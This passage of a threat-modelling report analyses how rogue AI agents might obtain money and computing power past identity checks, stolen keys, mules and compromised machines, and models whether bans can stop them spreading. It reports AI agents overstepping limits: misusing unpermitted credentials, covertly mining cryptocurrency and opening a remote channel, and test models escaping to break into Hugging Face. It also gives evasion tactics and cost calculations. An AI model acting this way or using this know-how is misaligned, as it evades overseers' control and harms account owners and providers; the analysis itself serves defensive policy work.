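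Buying a phone number doesn't always get an account verified. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The difference depended largely on whether a number came from an ordinary SIM card or from a virtual service, which many platforms can recognise. At the average American price, a 21% success rate works out at about $1.24 per working account. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, adds that a failed registration can get the buyer's IP address banned. This is evidence that one failure can spoil later attempts, a problem that RepliBench's clean restarts leave out.

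These prices are trivial compared with the cost of running a model. An agent with $100 could buy several hundred American phone verifications at the average price, while one small GPU costs $500 or more a month. But a verification only gets the agent past the phone step. An Amazon shopping account at $0.12, for example, doesn't give it an AWS account with a working payment method.

### Money mules

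A money mule is a person who moves someone else's money through their own bank account, knowingly or not. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks don't stop mules, because the bank has correctly identified its customer.

People willing to lend their identities are not hard to find. In one 2023 operation, Europol and its partner police forces identified 10,759 money mules and 474 people who recruited them. Some people lend their identities for purposes other than moving money. In July 2026, FinCEN warned banks about fraud rings that enrol students to collect federal student aid. Some of these students are "ghosts" with stolen or invented identities, and others are complicit "straw students", according to Orrick's *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026). Some of the fraudsters allegedly used AI to do the coursework.

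FATF describes a scenario in which AI agents recruit money mules, manage hundreds of their accounts and move millions of dollars a month in small payments. It says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases, but not that an agent has done this. The recruiting is the more plausible part, since it consists mostly of writing persuasive messages to strangers. GPT-4 hired a worker that way in 2023, with a good deal of help from researchers.

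Using a mule carries risks that a forged document doesn't. The mule legally owns the account and can empty it, stop answering or go to the police. A criminal gang can threaten a mule who steals from it, but an agent that exists only as software has fewer ways to enforce a deal.

### North Korean workers and their American helpers

North Korean remote workers are a closer comparison to AI agents than bank fraudsters are, because they keep up false identities for months. They take programming jobs at foreign companies under other people's names and send the wages to their government. Employers check identity documents and often interview candidates by video, yet many have hired these workers.

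US Justice Department prosecutions show how much human help this took. Christina Chapman, who was sentenced to 102 months in prison in July 2025, used 68 stolen identities to help workers get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. Chapman ran the companies' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the United States, and she received some of their wages in her bank accounts.

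In another case, announced in June 2025, a scheme used the identities of more than 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Six helpers in the United States hosted laptops, and some of them set up companies and bank accounts to receive the money. The six earned at least $696,000 from the scheme, which brought in more than $5 million. This suggests that willing helpers cost around 14% of the income, which an agent with a profitable business could afford.

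The stolen identities evidently passed the checks. But the workers were abroad, so they needed help to get an American address, a computer that connected from it and a bank account that could take American wages. An agent renting a server could do without some of this help, since it needs no laptop delivered. It would still need the bank account to be paid like an ordinary employee, although some payment services require no proof of identity.

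The comparison also overstates how well an agent would do, because the workers are people who can appear in a video interview, answer an unexpected question about their home town and show the same face at later meetings.

### Cards, disputes and frozen money after sign-up

Checks continue after sign-up. According to the Dutch central bank, DNB, banks must legally monitor customers for as long as the account is open and report unusual transactions. Card issuers also score each payment separately, so a card that was accepted once can later be declined.

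The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put card fraud at only 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023, or 31 cents in every €1,000. This figure mainly reflects how much honest shopping people do, so it is a poor guide to a fraudster's chance of success. Figures from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, are a better guide. It reported that its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 and failed to prevent £722 million. By value, about a third of the attempted fraud that banks know of got through.

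An agent that pays its cloud provider with a stolen card is billed every month, and each charge gives the issuer another chance to decline it and the card's owner another chance to notice it on a statement. If one charge in three succeeded and the charges were independent, only one stolen card in 27 would work three times in a row. The true share is probably higher, because charges are not independent: a card that has already paid a merchant looks safer the next time.

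A chargeback comes later and does more damage to the agent, because it gives the provider a strong reason to close the account and look for similar ones. The agent already has access by then, so a chargeback only limits how long it can stay.

An agent that receives money can be detected through a different set of signals. FinCEN tells banks to look more closely at new accounts with rapid transactions, many rejected payments or chargebacks, connections that don't fit the customer's profile, and groups of similar accounts that seem to act together. It also lists deposits that are immediately withdrawn by methods that are hard to reverse. Several copies of one agent, each running the same small business from a rented server, could easily match three or four of these descriptions even if their only fraud was the false name.

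Freezing an account works only on money that is still in it, so thieves empty accounts quickly. FATF describes a company that paid $25 million to criminals after a video meeting with deepfaked executives, and the authorities managed to freeze only part of the money. An agent saving for next month's servers would have more to lose from a freeze than such a thief. It would also struggle to get the money released, because the bank would ask the account holder to prove their identity.

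Identity fraud can nevertheless pay enough to rent computing hardware. Das and colleagues cite an estimate of $27 billion in US identity-fraud losses in 2024 across 18 million victims, an average of $1,500 each. A thief who kept all of that $1,500 could rent a small GPU for between six weeks and three months. They also cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related cybercrime in 2025, with losses above $800 million, though people were behind these crimes as well as the identity fraud.

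### The effect of each check on an agent

The table gives the most likely effect of each check on a capable agent that starts with a little money and no human help.

| Check | Main effect | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Adds cost, usually well under a dollar | Little left to weaken |
| Picture of a document | Adds cost and some delay; blocks at the better companies | A company with a poor checker |
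| Document and selfie, both as pictures | Delays; the bank may find the fake on a later review | A stolen document and an altered face |
| Live face check | Probably blocks at the better companies, which forces reliance on a person | Synthetic video that responds convincingly to instructions |
| Passport chip | Blocks, and forces reliance on a person with a real passport | An option to use a photograph instead |
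| Official records | Blocks invented people | Stolen personal details |
| Card scoring and chargebacks | Delays, then closes the account | A card whose owner consents |
| Monitoring of a bank account | Shortens the account's life | Behaviour that resembles an ordinary customer's |

A willing accomplice passes the first six checks. The last two still apply, but they are based on how the money moves, not on the identity on file.

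The conclusion about live face checks is the least certain because it rests on a prototype tested with six people and on official tests that used physical spoofs. A bank could settle part of the question by letting testers send agents through its sign-up process as invented customers, then closing the accounts.

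## Which ways of getting money and computing power need no new account?

An agent that can get money or computing power without opening an account avoids the checks on new customers. In March 2026, human thieves began using a stolen key to a model developer's services, and they consumed about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. They didn't need to open an account, provide a card or solve a CAPTCHA, because the key belonged to a customer the developer already trusted. An agent might also use an account its owner has lent it, a computer it has broken into, cryptocurrency, or a person who acts on its behalf. On most of these routes, the main obstacle is that whoever already pays the bill might notice, rather than a company's check on new customers.

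### What owners lend

Agents usually get computing power from their owners. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that ran experiments in training language models for about four days. They used about $10,800 of GPU time, at $3.49 per GPU per hour, the median rental price for that class of chip. The researchers had arranged the machines, so the agents did not have to sign up for them. The platform that supplied the GPUs took back three of the four servers during the run, which shows that agents can lose borrowed machines whenever the provider chooses.

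Agents have also used credentials lent to them in ways the owners did not intend. In an experiment in *RSIGym* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 5 had a fixed budget for research services. Its environment also held the credentials for its own model, which the researchers paid for separately. The agent found these credentials, confirmed that using them left its budget unchanged, and sent requests to about 14 models, although the researchers had permitted only one for that purpose. A second AI program monitoring the agent reported it, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth $0.06 in total. The credentials were valid, so the services that answered had no obvious reason to refuse.

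*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of an agent model called ROME, describes a more serious case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside break-in, but the alerts recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being asked, the agent had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and, in one instance, had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address.

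Mining turns computing power into money without a customer, an employer or a bank, so this agent took a real step towards funding itself, though on GPUs its owners had supplied and could take away. The researchers describe diverted computing power and higher costs, but no purchases by the agent. Mining is also one of the activities cloud providers look for most actively, which is how the team found out.

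### Agents with wallets

Any person or program that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the regulators who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not anticipate software that transacts with no human involved.

Companies now sell wallets designed for agents, and the owner provides most of what these wallets need to work. Lightning Labs promises customers in *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) that an agent can reach only the budget they have granted. Alby, another wallet company, describes a set-up in which the owner starts the wallet software and creates a connection for the agent. The agent can then check the balance, decide what to buy and pay invoices, while the owner limits how much it can lose. Alby also offers a tool that lets an agent manage the wallet software itself, including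 creating new connections with monthly budgets. An owner who installs this tool gives up some of the control that the budget was supposed to provide.

An agent can keep going without its owner's money only if it earns at least as much as it spends. *Self-Sovereign Agent* writes this condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

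The documented earnings are small. A blog called samiopenlife, which presents itself as the work of an AI agent, reports spending $2,370 and earning $50 over 79 days. That covered about 2% of its costs, so someone else presumably paid the remaining $29 or so a day. Nobody has audited these figures, so they are weak evidence. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that did better, publishing more than 2,000 blog posts and earning about $200 in a week. At *Athanor*'s price, $200 rents two GPUs for a little over a day.

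Agents may well earn more now. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of these acceptably when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But the index doesn't require an agent to find clients, get paid or keep an account on a freelancing website. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that such websites will flag or ban agents they identify.

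Some sellers of model access and some cloud services accept cryptocurrency, which avoids the card check and the bank's identity check. The seller can still limit new customers, reject a suspicious connection, shut down a machine that attracts complaints, or ask for identification. An agent that earns ordinary money also has to convert it to cryptocurrency, and exchanges in many countries must identify their customers. Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a public, hard-to-erase ledger. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but an investigator who links one address to a rented server can often trace where the money came from.

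An agent that funds itself but runs in only one place still depends on its host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* treats this dependence as the agent's weak point, because whoever shuts down the machine stops the agent, however much money it has.

### The theft of METR's key

The stolen key belonged to the evaluator METR. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server that was meant to require a Google login. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An outsider found the server and got an agent on it to reveal the key, which gave access to a developer's public models. The thieves used $600,000 worth of credits, but METR did not lose that amount because the developer had given it the credits for free.

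That averages about $29,000 a day over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because it was used to running enormous tests and seeing error messages that meant nothing. Not all staff could see on its internal dashboard when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a rate limit. METR also paid nothing for the credits, so it received no bill that might have alerted it. The developer offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

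Paying customers have also lost large sums, usually faster. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes how thieves spent two days in February 2026 using a key that belonged to a team of three developers in Mexico. The charges averaged $41,000 a day, more than METR's, while the team's normal bill was $180 a month. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has dealt with thefts in which criminals used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them.

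An agent that uses a stolen key avoids every check at sign-up. The account already has a real owner, a payment history and often a raised quota, which a new customer might need months to earn. The remaining controls are rate limits, spending caps and monitoring for unusual use. METR's case shows that these do little if nobody has set a cap and heavy use is normal.

AI agents have also used other people's credentials. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to find the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026). During the attack, they used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. They also used several public web tools without breaking into any account.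 The four accounts helped the models carry out the attack, but the models were running on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense.

### Hosted access and running one's own weights

At *Athanor*'s price, $600,000 would rent about 340 GPUs for three weeks, enough to run about 170 copies of a model that needs two GPUs. METR's thieves did not get control of any GPUs, because an API key gives access to a model's replies but not to its weights or to a machine on which to install another model.

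How much this difference matters to an agent depends on which model it runs on. If it runs on the developer's model, a stolen key can power more copies of it until the developer cancels the key, which stops them all. If it runs on its own copy of published weights, a key to a different model gives it a capable assistant that may help it earn money or write software, but it still lacks a second machine to run on.

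Running the weights requires specific hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* ran a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on two 80-gigabyte GPUs and one with 27 billion on a single GPU. Renting two GPUs continuously at *Athanor*'s price would cost about $5,000 a month. The company renting out the machine could switch the copy off, but no model developer could, because the copy would run entirely on that machine.

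Several companies may host the same open-weight model, so an agent built on it can buy replies from one company and move to another if the first closes its account. The agent would still depend on hosts and accounts, but no single company could stop it.

Thieves can turn hosted access into money by reselling it. Unit 42 describes a grey market where resellers offer access to leading models at a fraction of the official price, often using stolen keys, and let customers buy credits anonymously. If METR's thieves had resold their $600,000 of credits for a tenth of the list price, a fraction invented here for illustration, the $60,000 would rent two GPUs for nearly a year. But renting them from an ordinary cloud provider requires an account, so an agent that resold stolen credits could still need to open one.

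An agent could buy from the same market as well as sell to it. Unit 42 warns that resellers may send customers' requests to worse models than advertised and read what customers send. An agent that relied on a reseller for model access couldn't be sure which model was making its decisions.

### Compromised machines

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* found that agents could break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and install working copies of a model there, and that some copies could then do the same.

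Breaking into a computer avoids all the customer checks, because the machine's owner has already passed them. The obstacles are the owner's security and the hardware, since few office computers or web servers can run a large model. An intruder who uses the owner's cloud account to start new machines is limited by the owner's quota and adds to the owner's bill.

The machines that could hold a large model are expensive, so their owners try to keep them busy. In *Athanor*'s experiment, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. An intruder's copy on such a system would have to slow down or displace someone's work, and that person would probably investigate. GPUs that sit idle for days are a better target, as are those in organisations where nobody checks. How far this route could go depends heavily on how many of these GPUs an intruder could reach, which is unknown.

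### People who act for the agent

Someone can also open accounts for an agent, as money mules do for criminals, or run a copy on a home computer, which requires no sign-up check. A home computer can run a small model, or a larger one if its owner has bought the hardware for it.

Such a person might want a share of the profits. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three arrangements between a developer and an agent's copies. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer profits but can stop them by withdrawing the money. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer has neither income nor financial control. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that arrangements that pay the developer will appear earlier than full independence. The third arrangement raises the most concern about third-party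 checks, because the developer has a reason to keep providing genuine documents and accounts but can't cut off the agent's funds.

Other helpers may not know they are working for an AI agent. A freelancer who sets up a server for a client they never see has no particular reason to suspect it. But helpers can stop at any time, and unlike the agent, they have a name and an address that can be used to trace them.

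### What each route avoids and leaves in place

The table roughly compares the options for an agent trying to run copies of itself. The durations are judgements, since nobody has measured them for agents.

| Route | Checks avoided | Checks that remain | Computing power | How long it may last | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's account | All those at sign-up | Budget, quota, owner's and provider's monitoring | Whatever the owner has arranged, from a few dollars to many GPUs | Until the owner objects or stops paying | Bills and logs that lead to the owner |
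| Stolen credentials | Sign-up, card and identity checks | Rate limits, spending caps, misuse detection | Possibly very large, but often only hosted access | Days to weeks at high volume; perhaps longer at low volume | Use the owner can't explain, and connection records |
| Compromised machine | All customer checks | The machine's security, network monitoring | Usually too little for a large model | Until someone notices or reinstalls the machine | Files, processes and traffic on the machine |
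| Cryptocurrency service without identity checks | Card and bank checks | The host's limits and abuse rules | Whatever the wallet can pay for | Until the money runs out or the host objects | Usually a public payment record |
| Human helper | Identity and liveness checks, which the helper passes | Quotas, payment and behaviour monitoring | Whatever the helper can buy or owns | As long as the helper is willing | A person whom the police can question |

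### How far policing limits these routes

Someone who trusts third-party checks could reply that an agent that avoids sign-up pages still faces other defences, because victims of theft complain and companies respond. Okta, a company that sells login software, says some AI providers now detect stolen access, log the affected users out automatically and remove their payment cards from the account. After the theft it suffered, METR added spending alerts where it could and began monitoring keys for unusual use. In May 2026 it learned from a tip-off that attackers making heavy use of AI agents had targeted it again, possibly to get access to leading models. It shut down nearly all its public-facing services while it investigated, and found no evidence that the attackers had reached non-public data.

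The reply is weaker for small operations. An agent that used $30 of stolen access a day would consume about a thousandth of what METR's thieves did. Nobody would notice that in the total bill of an organisation that routinely runs enormous tests. The same $30 would raise the Mexican team's bill, normally about $6 a day, to six times its usual size. A careful agent would therefore be safer stealing from a large victim, and a spending cap set high enough for a large customer's real work would not stop it. The monitor in *RSIGym* caught a misuse of six cents because it read everything the agent did. A model developer can inspect the requests it receives, but a company that rents out servers usually sees much less of what its customers do.

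Policing works better against a large operation that runs its own weights. A thousand copies using two GPUs each would cost about $5 million a month at the price in *Athanor*. Even if thieves could exchange stolen credits for GPU time at full value, a theft the size of METR's would keep those copies running for less than four days. The operation would need about eight such thefts a month, each from a new victim with a strong reason to investigate. If it stole the GPUs directly, it would need 2,000 of them, and their owners would notice missing capacity as well as an unexplained bill.

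Large operations that resell hosted access already survive this kind of policing. Unit 42 says the grey market's resellers can make tens of millions of API calls a day, running up hundreds of thousands of dollars in usage fees. When victims discover the theft and cancel their keys, the resellers replace them from a large supply of stolen credentials. These resellers are people with paying customers and established suppliers. An agent would have to build or join such a business and find new keys at least as fast as it lost old ones.

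## If some accounts get through, do bans and limits still stop an agent from spreading?

An agent that occasionally gets past a sign-up check will still die out if companies close its accounts faster than it can replace them. A simple model shows how fast companies would have to close them. The model's inputs are invented because nobody has measured them for AI agents, so the results show which quantities matter most but don't predict what a real agent would achieve.

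### The growth condition

Suppose that each live account runs one copy of an agent, and that each copy keeps trying to open more accounts. Let *a* be the number of attempts per live account per day (a rate here, not the probability it stood for earlier), *p* the share of attempts that succeed, and *L* the account lifetime in days. The number of accounts grows only if each account produces more than one successor before it closes:

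*a* × *p* × *L* > 1

With one attempt every two days (*a* = 0.5) and one success in ten (*p* = 0.1), an account produces a successor every 20 days on average. If accounts last 14 days on average, each produces an average of 0.7 successors and the population shrinks. If they last 30 days, each produces 1.5 and the population grows. Assuming the risk of a ban is the same every day, the number of accounts halves about every 32 days in the first case and doubles about every 42 days in the second.

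Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach a condition of the same form for agents that spread by breaking into computers:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

An agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. In τ, the time an attempt takes, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents. The number of active agents, *N*, grows if κ*q* is greater than μ. The size of *N* doesn't affect whether it grows, because a population twice as large gains and loses twice as many agents.

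Starting size does affect whether a population survives its first few weeks. With a product of 1.5 and a constant daily risk, a population that starts from one account dies out two times in three, because the company often closes the account before it has produced a successor. One that starts from ten independent accounts dies out about 2% of the time. This is a reason to limit what agents have before anyone loses control of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on the number of agents and on cumulative spending among the few measures available to an organisation that deploys agents.

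### How long false accounts last

On ordinary websites, the lifetimes of abusive accounts range from minutes to years. *TorrentGuard* (2011) studied people who uploaded fake files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and found that the heaviest uploaders' accounts lasted 92 minutes on average. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) followed spam campaigns that spread phone numbers on social networks. About 35% of the accounts that the networks eventually suspended had lasted less than a day after their first post, while one had lasted 158 days. *In a World That Counts* (2015) studied fake activity on YouTube. In one group of fake accounts, the most common age was six to 18 months, and the oldest account was more than six years old.

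These were free accounts, and most cost their hosts little. Cloud providers have more to lose, so they have more reason to act quickly, but they don't appear to publish comparable figures.

An average lifetime can hide a few long-lived accounts. Suppose a company closes 90 of every 100 false accounts after one day, but the other ten last 300 days. The average lifetime is then about 31 days, and the population grows, but takes around seven months to double. The company could truthfully report that it removes 90% of false accounts within a day. Halving either the number of accounts that survive the first day or the time those accounts last would reduce the product to about 0.8 and reverse the growth.

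Some evidence suggests that an account's risk of being banned falls as it ages. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri et al., 2022) examined suspensions during the war in Ukraine and that year's French election, and found that Twitter suspended new accounts significantly earlier than old ones. But the study had to estimate suspension dates from each account's last appearance in its data. Old accounts are also more likely to belong to genuine users, so the pattern doesn't prove that a false account becomes safer as it ages.

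### Sign-up costs, rent and frozen money

If each attempt costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, a working account costs $200, or about $14 a day over 14 days. The $20 estimate is generous for a website that requires only a phone code, which usually costs well under a dollar, but it may be too low for a company that checks identity documents and faces.

Renting GPUs costs far more than signing up. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the H100, a common data-centre GPU, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A new customer with no contract is more likely to pay the advertised price, which comes to $678 a day for eight H100s. Sign-up adds only about 2% to that. It would cost as much as the rent only if each attempt cost about $950 or the company closed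 each account within about seven hours.

More expensive sign-up hurts an agent proportionally more if it rents a small server and buys its replies from a hosted model than if it rents GPUs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay about the first kind of agent, estimates that the text files that distinguish one agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, and notes that some free hosting services are good enough to run a copy. The agent behind the samiopenlife blog reported total costs of about $30 a day, so another $14 for sign-up would raise them by almost half.

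A ban can also cost the agent money it has already paid in or earned. A company that closes an account may keep prepaid credit, and a payment service may hold a balance while it investigates. Let *s* be the cost of one attempt and *F* the money lost when an account closes. To pay for its own replacement, each account must earn the following amount per day on top of its rent:

(*s*/*p* + *F*) / *L*

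The table applies this to an agent renting eight H100s, with one attempt in ten succeeding.

| Cost of an attempt | Money lost at closure | Account lifetime | Surplus needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | None | 14 days | $14 |
| $40 | None | 14 days | $29 |
| $20 | One week's rent ($4,744) | 14 days | $353 |
| $40 | One week's rent ($4,744) | 14 days | $367 |
| $20 | One week's rent ($4,744) | 30 days | $165 |

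Doubling the price of an attempt adds $14 a day, whereas freezing a week's rent adds $339. Once money is at risk, the account's lifetime matters much more, because a shorter-lived account gives the agent fewer days to recover the same loss.

The surplus may be hard to earn honestly. Companies can run similar models and sell the same work without losing money to bans, so they can charge less than the agent needs to charge. An agent using stolen access pays no rent and largely avoids this competition.

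An agent can still gain from a banned account if the provider bills after use. If the provider bills at the end of the month and closes the account on day 14, the agent has used $9,489 of computing time without paying for it, and the provider loses more from the ban than the agent does. Providers can avoid this by requiring prepayment or by setting quotas that keep new customers off expensive machines.

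### Linked bans, waiting periods and shared accounts

So far the model has assumed that accounts are independent and identical. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping *a* at 0.5 per copy and *p* at 0.1 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Account lifetime before the change | Successors per account |
|---|---|---|
| Each ban also closes one linked account, on average | 30 days | 0.75 |
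| A new account cannot run a copy for its first 14 days | 30 days | 0.8 |
| Each account runs three copies | 14 days | 2.1 |
| The success rate rises to 15% | 14 days | 1.05 |

Linked bans are powerful because a mistake made on one account can get others closed too. If each ban leads to one extra closure, the average account lasts half as long. In this example, growth stops once each ban leads the company to close more than 0.5 extra accounts on average.

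Large websites have done this kind of linking for years. *In a World That Counts* describes a method that started from seed accounts and searched YouTube activity records for others connected to them. Reviewers confirmed that all the accounts in the highest-confidence group were fake, as were 98% of those in a second group. One account turned up in searches from 64 seeds. Many of the accounts had existed for months or years, so linking can catch accounts that have survived a long time on their own. The results show that the method rarely flagged genuine users, but they don't show how many fakes it missed.

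Copies of one agent may be easier to link to each other than human fraudsters are, because the copies run the same software and may share a wallet or write similar messages.

Companies may also remove accounts in batches. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) infers that Twitter did this with bots that pushed false topics onto its list of trends. About 40% of the bots were gone by February 2023. Removing that share of the growing population in the first example would set it back by only about a month, so the company would have to repeat the removal monthly to keep the population level.

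A waiting period for GPUs stops an agent only if the agent needs GPUs for its next attempt. An agent that calls a hosted model can start applying for accounts on its first day. An agent that runs its own weights loses almost half of a 30-day lifetime to a 14-day wait, and its costs may start before the wait ends.

If the agent runs three copies on each account, it gets three times as many attempts without needing more accounts, but a ban affects all three copies and the account is three times as active. The quota limits how many copies can share an account, particularly if each copy needs its own GPUs.

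Agents that learn from their failures need to improve only slightly to spread. With a 14-day lifetime, the population grows once the success rate passes 14.3%, so raising it from 10% to 15% is enough. Companies also learn, and changing the sign-up form could make what the agents learned useless.

Agents could learn faster together. Crawley and Tanaka model this by letting the success rate rise with the size of the population:

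*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*_ref) × (*N*/*N*_ref)^(−β)

Here *p*_ref is the success rate that testers measured with *N*_ref agents, and β describes how much additional agents help. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. Populations below about 463 agents then shrink, while larger ones grow, even though no individual agent is more capable. A test with 16 agents would wrongly suggest that the model could not spread.

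The threshold depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this purpose. Doubling β lowers the threshold from 463 agents to about 86, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka say that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of up to 16 agents, and that their own model doesn't show whether any existing population is near a threshold.

Two of their assumptions also fit account creation poorly. They assume that a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the population, as it might if the group found a flaw that every member could exploit. A successful sign-up normally yields one account, though cooperation could still help if one copy found out which company had weak checks and told the others. They also assume that the risk of loss stays constant as the population grows, which would be untrue with linked bans, and they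 suggest relaxing this assumption in future versions.

### Can companies block purchases of computing power?

People who work on AI safety disagreed about this in an online discussion that began in 2024. One participant, who doubted that rogue agents were a major threat, argued that agents would be easier to detect and shut down the more work they did. The participant thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

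Others replied that large numbers of GPUs, including gaming cards, are already privately owned or available from sellers who ask few questions. They thought that dozens or hundreds of small, separate groups of agents could survive even a determined effort to remove them. But they agreed that companies and governments could limit the scale of such operations and keep them from getting most of the GPU supply. One participant reported renting three machines, each with eight H100s, a week earlier without any KYC check. At the October price, the three machines would cost about $2,000 a day. The anecdote shows that a human customer could rent them, but not how long a rogue agent could have kept them.

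In these terms, the sceptic's first claim is that *L* falls as *a* rises. Growth depends on their product, so this helps defenders only if *L* falls faster than *a* rises. The evidence from websites is discouraging for defenders. On The Pirate Bay, accounts that uploaded about ten fake files lasted 92 minutes, while those that uploaded one or two lasted 253 minutes. The busier accounts uploaded at least five times as many files in just over a third of the time, and about 70% of the leading fake publishers used that approach. Among the Turkish Twitter bots, accounts that had taken part in more than 20 attacks were about as likely to have disappeared as those that had taken part in one.

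The Pirate Bay's heavy uploaders succeeded by doing all their work within seconds of signing up. A rate limit spreads the work out, so the account can be banned before most of it is done. The two websites may also have been worse at detecting activity than a cloud provider that meters every hour of use.

The claim that companies can block purchases is about *p*, and the weakest seller affects *p* most. EconoTimes found advertised H100 prices from 34 providers. Suppose that 33 of them refuse every application from a rogue agent and one accepts half. An agent that applies at random succeeds about 1.5% of the time, too rarely to grow with a 30-day lifetime. Once it learns where to apply, it succeeds 50% of the time, but all its accounts are then with one company, which can compare them and close them together.

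Blocking is more likely to work against agents built on very large models. A participant in the discussion suggested that a leading model might need eight to 12 machines with eight GPUs each. At the October price, running one copy would cost roughly $5,400 to $8,100 a day, which would make the agent a conspicuous customer. An agent using a smaller model that fits on one or two GPUs would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary business.

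Scarcity also limits large purchases, even when nobody is looking for rogue agents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU had sold out in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had reached $2.35 an hour by March. Eight H100s would cost about $165,000 for the year at that price. A company signing such a contract has good reason to check who the customer is, and an agent whose accounts last only a few weeks would struggle to fulfil it.

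Agents that use hosted models don't need to buy GPUs, so companies would have to block something other than chip sales. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts could shut down the servers, model providers could refuse the requests and financial companies could cut off the money. It also points to security flaws in the agents' own software. The essay expects stopping these agents to be anywhere from simple to very difficult, because a copy can look like any other web application that calls a language model.

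Splitting into separate groups would protect agents from linked bans, but each group would need its own accounts and money. The groups would also lose much of the benefit of learning from one another, because any channel for sharing lessons, such as the public messages on GitHub in July 2026, could lead investigators from one group to the next.

In the model, detection might limit a population without eliminating it. If each ban in the growing example, with a 30-day lifetime, also exposed 1% of the agent's other accounts, ten accounts would still grow in number, because a ban would rarely lead to another. At about 50 accounts, each ban would close half an extra account on average, and growth would stop. If better separation between accounts reduced the exposed share to 0.1%, the limit would rise to about 500. On these assumptions, the sceptic is right that size makes agents easier to stop,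 but a small population could keep going for a long time.

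## Could the checks be made stronger, and at what cost?

Stricter checks could stop a population of agents from growing by reducing the share of sign-ups that succeed or the time that false accounts last. Of the main proposals, identity checks on customers who rent GPUs look the most useful against a rogue agent, but only if they cover far smaller rentals than their designers intended. Every proposal also places some burden on honest customers, and companies can't avoid this by blocking all programs, because some programs now act for honest customers.

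### Customers that use agents

Automated programs send about 57% of all web requests, according to Cloudflare figures reported in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites and sells protection against bots. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes people whose browsing no longer looks human, such as a chief executive whose browser summarises the news and a fan whose program buys concert tickets when sales open at night. A shop that blocks such visitors loses sales. Visa (2025) warned merchants that their bot detection could block legitimate purchases.

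A person can also hand a visit over to an AI agent partway through. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe shoppers who browse a store themselves and then leave the checkout to an AI assistant. A CAPTCHA at the start of that visit would correctly detect a human, but it wouldn't show the shop who completed the checkout.

Websites have begun to sort automated visitors by purpose. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 its default policy for new customers would treat AI search, agents acting for users and training-data collection separately, according to FutureCIO (2026). A rogue agent no longer has to pass as a human on a website that allows agents, but it may have to appear to be acting for a user.

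A shop that refused every AI agent today would lose little business. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard, that agents handle 0.4% of online purchases and 0.2% of the money spent. Refusing them will probably become more expensive, because Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months.

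### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent identify itself to websites. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes the web address in each one. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. It can then recognise the agent on later visits and limit or block it by that web address, even if the agent connects from a different machine.

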